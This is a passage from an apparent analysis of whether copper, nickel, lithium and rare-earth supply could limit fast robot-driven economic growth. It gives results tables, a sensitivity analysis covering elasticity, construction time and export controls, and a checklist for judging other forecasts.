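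The later doublings are less certain. If copper supply can grow no faster than 28% a year, it takes 2.8 years to double and falls another 0.8 to 1.8 years behind with each doubling. But that rate is what human crews achieved. Once robots have enough mines under construction, the economy can double every 1.2 years even with a four-year wait for each mine, so the two-year delay would happen only once.

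### Results

In the first two cases, "extra metal" means the metal for the robots built in the final year. In the third, it means the increase in yearly use by year four. The growth rates include ordinary demand.

| Case and metal | Extra metal (t) | Growth needed per year (fastest past growth) | Price multiple | New supply in time | Metal that buyers could free | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
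| 1: Copper | 80,000 | 1.6% (11%) | 1.00 to 1.03 | 4 million t | none needed | no real constraint |
| 1: Nickel | 15,000 | 3.7% (9%) | 1.00 to 1.03 | existing surplus | most, with nickel-free batteries | no real constraint |
| 1: Lithium | 3,000 | 7.8% (43%) | 1.01 to 1.02 | existing surplus | none needed | no real constraint |
| 1: NdPr | 9,200 | 5.4% (16%) | 1.2 to 2.3 | about 30,000 t at China's past pace | 7,500 t by redesign | higher cost |
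| 1: Dysprosium and terbium | 570 | 5.6% (no good record) | 1.2 to 2.6 | depends on quotas | 460 t by redesign | higher cost |
| 2: Copper | 1.6 million | 1.9% (11%) | 1.06 to 1.3 | up to 7.9 million t with scrap | 1.9 million t in buildings | higher cost |
| 2: Nickel | 310,000 | 3.9% (9%) | 1.03 to 1.07 | 370,000 t added each year at Indonesia's past pace | most, with nickel-free batteries | no real constraint |
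| 2: Lithium | 62,000 | 8.1% (43%) | 1.03 to 1.12 | 68,000 t added each year at the 2025 pace | some, with sodium batteries | no real constraint |
| 2: NdPr | 189,000 | 9.4% (16%) | 2.5 to 61 | enough at China's past pace | 154,000 t by redesign | higher cost |
| 2: Dysprosium and terbium | 11,700 | 10% (no good record) | 2.7 to 90 | depends on quotas | 9,500 t by redesign | higher cost |
| 3: Copper | 28 million | 19% (11%) | 2.0 to 570 | 13 million t in year five | 7 million t | delay of about 2 years |
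| 3: Nickel | 3.9 million | 19% (9%) | 2.2 to 250 | 4.3 million t if Indonesia repeats its boom | some, in batteries and steel | higher cost, or up to 4 years' delay if Indonesia restricts output |
| 3: Lithium | 290,000 | 19% (43%) | 1.4 to 3.8 | 500,000 t at the 2020–2025 pace | some, with sodium batteries | higher cost |
| 3: NdPr | 96,000 | 21% (16%) | 3.4 to 420 | 73,000 t at China's past pace | 15,000 t in robots and cars | delay of up to 1 year |
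| 3: Dysprosium and terbium | 5,300 | 21% (no good record) | 3.4 to 450 | depends on quotas | 1,900 t in robots and cars | delay until China or Myanmar expands |

Lithium's 43% figure is from 2015 to 2018, when the industry was very small. Multiples in the hundreds mean the metal would not arrive on schedule.

### Which inputs change a verdict

Each row changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

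| Input | Change | Case and metal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of supply | 0.1 to 0.05 | 1: copper | none; the price rises 7% |
| Elasticity of supply | 0.9 to 0.2 | 2: NdPr, today's motors | higher cost becomes delay or redesign |
| Elasticity of supply | 0.1 to 0.9 | 3: copper | none; output still doesn't double on time |
| Construction time | human crews instead of robots | 3: copper | delay grows from 2 to nearly 10 years |
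| Metal per unit of output | half of copper use follows the growth of the machine stock | 3: copper | delay grows from 2 to 5 years |
| Metal per unit of output | all new power is solar with batteries | 3: lithium | higher cost becomes a delay of 1.5 years |
| Copper freed from existing uses | 12% to zero | 3: copper | delay grows slightly, to 2.3 years |
| Copper freed from existing uses | 12% to 25% | 3: copper | delay shrinks to 1 year |
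| Copper freed from existing uses | 12% to a third | 3: copper | no delay, but higher cost |
| Growth of the robot stock | doubling every year instead of every three | 2: NdPr, today's motors | higher cost becomes a delay of 5 years |
| Available supply | only magnets made outside China | 2: rare earths, today's motors | higher cost becomes a delay of 11 years |

Construction time matters most for copper. With human crews and a rush to build, mines and scrap would supply about 38 million tonnes in the tenth year. If supply then grew by 7.1% a year, as mine output did from 1907 to 1917, it would reach 49 million tonnes three to four years later. A forecaster who expects a fast first doubling therefore has to explain how the few robots available early on will build the mines.

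Assuming that copper use rises in proportion to energy is probably too favourable. If the stock of machines and power systems grew by 19% a year instead of 3%, with 3% still replaced each year, the half of copper use that goes into them would immediately rise to about 3.7 times its present level. It would double again within four years, bringing total copper use to about 116 million tonnes, twice as much as in the main calculation.

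The lithium estimate depends on the source of the power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* pairs solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The world uses an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity, so doubling that with solar would require 14 billion kWh of batteries. At 0.17 kg per kWh, they would contain 2.4 million tonnes of lithium, about eight times the output of 2025. If lithium miners kept up their pace of 2020 to 2025 and other buyers took no more than they do today, supplying that much would take five and a half years. Sodium batteries would reduce the need for lithium if factories could make enough of them.

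The timing of demand matters too. If the number of robots doubled every year and reached a billion in 2040, factories would build half of them in that last year. The NdPr requirement would grow by an average of 14% a year, which is within the record, but by more than 60% in the final year. Supply would arrive about five years late with today's motors and half a year late with redesigned ones. Miners who anticipated the demand could stockpile metal and shorten both delays.

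Export controls have the largest effect. Planned magnet plants outside China could supply about 18,000 tonnes of the magnet metals in 2035. If they sold everything to robot makers and their output grew by 16% a year from then on, they would supply enough for 205 million robots a year by about 2051, or just before 2040 with redesigned motors.

The same is true of the first case. Ten million robots built outside China would need about 570 tonnes of heavy rare earths, but only about 105 tonnes with redesigned motors, and MP Materials alone plans to produce 200 tonnes. New plants could also open by 2030 if companies ordered them now. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years, a fifth of the revenue from one year's sales of ten million robots. It also estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials outside the dominant supplier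 would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year, which makes stockpiles a cheap way to cover a short interruption.

Elasticity changes fewer verdicts than these other inputs do. The robots' demand for most metals is too small for elasticity to matter, and in the third case copper supply arrives late at any elasticity in the range. Elasticity matters most for rare earths, but nobody has measured it for them.

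### Checking someone else's test

- Does the test compare a stock with a flow? A billion robots contain 8 million tonnes of copper, 35% of a year's mine output, but factories building 205 million a year would use only 7%.
- Does it treat the average lead time as the response time? By that reasoning, no extra copper could arrive for about 17 years, yet idle mines can reopen within months.
- Does it treat current reserves as a ceiling? In the third case, total copper use would pass today's reserves between the eighth and tenth years, well after the first doubling. Resource figures also need care. Flanagan gives 2.1 billion tonnes of identified copper, but 600 million of that had already left the ground by 2015. The remaining 1.5 billion excludes an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits.
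- Does it treat a list of planned mines as a forecast? The IEA's 2025 outlook had copper mine output falling below 19 million tonnes by 2035, according to The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*. Companies rarely announce projects ten years ahead, so such lists almost always show a decline.
- Does it assume that every buyer can use world supply? China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. In April 2026, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and the gap for dysprosium later widened to 22-fold, so a test that used the Chinese price would be badly wrong for a European factory.
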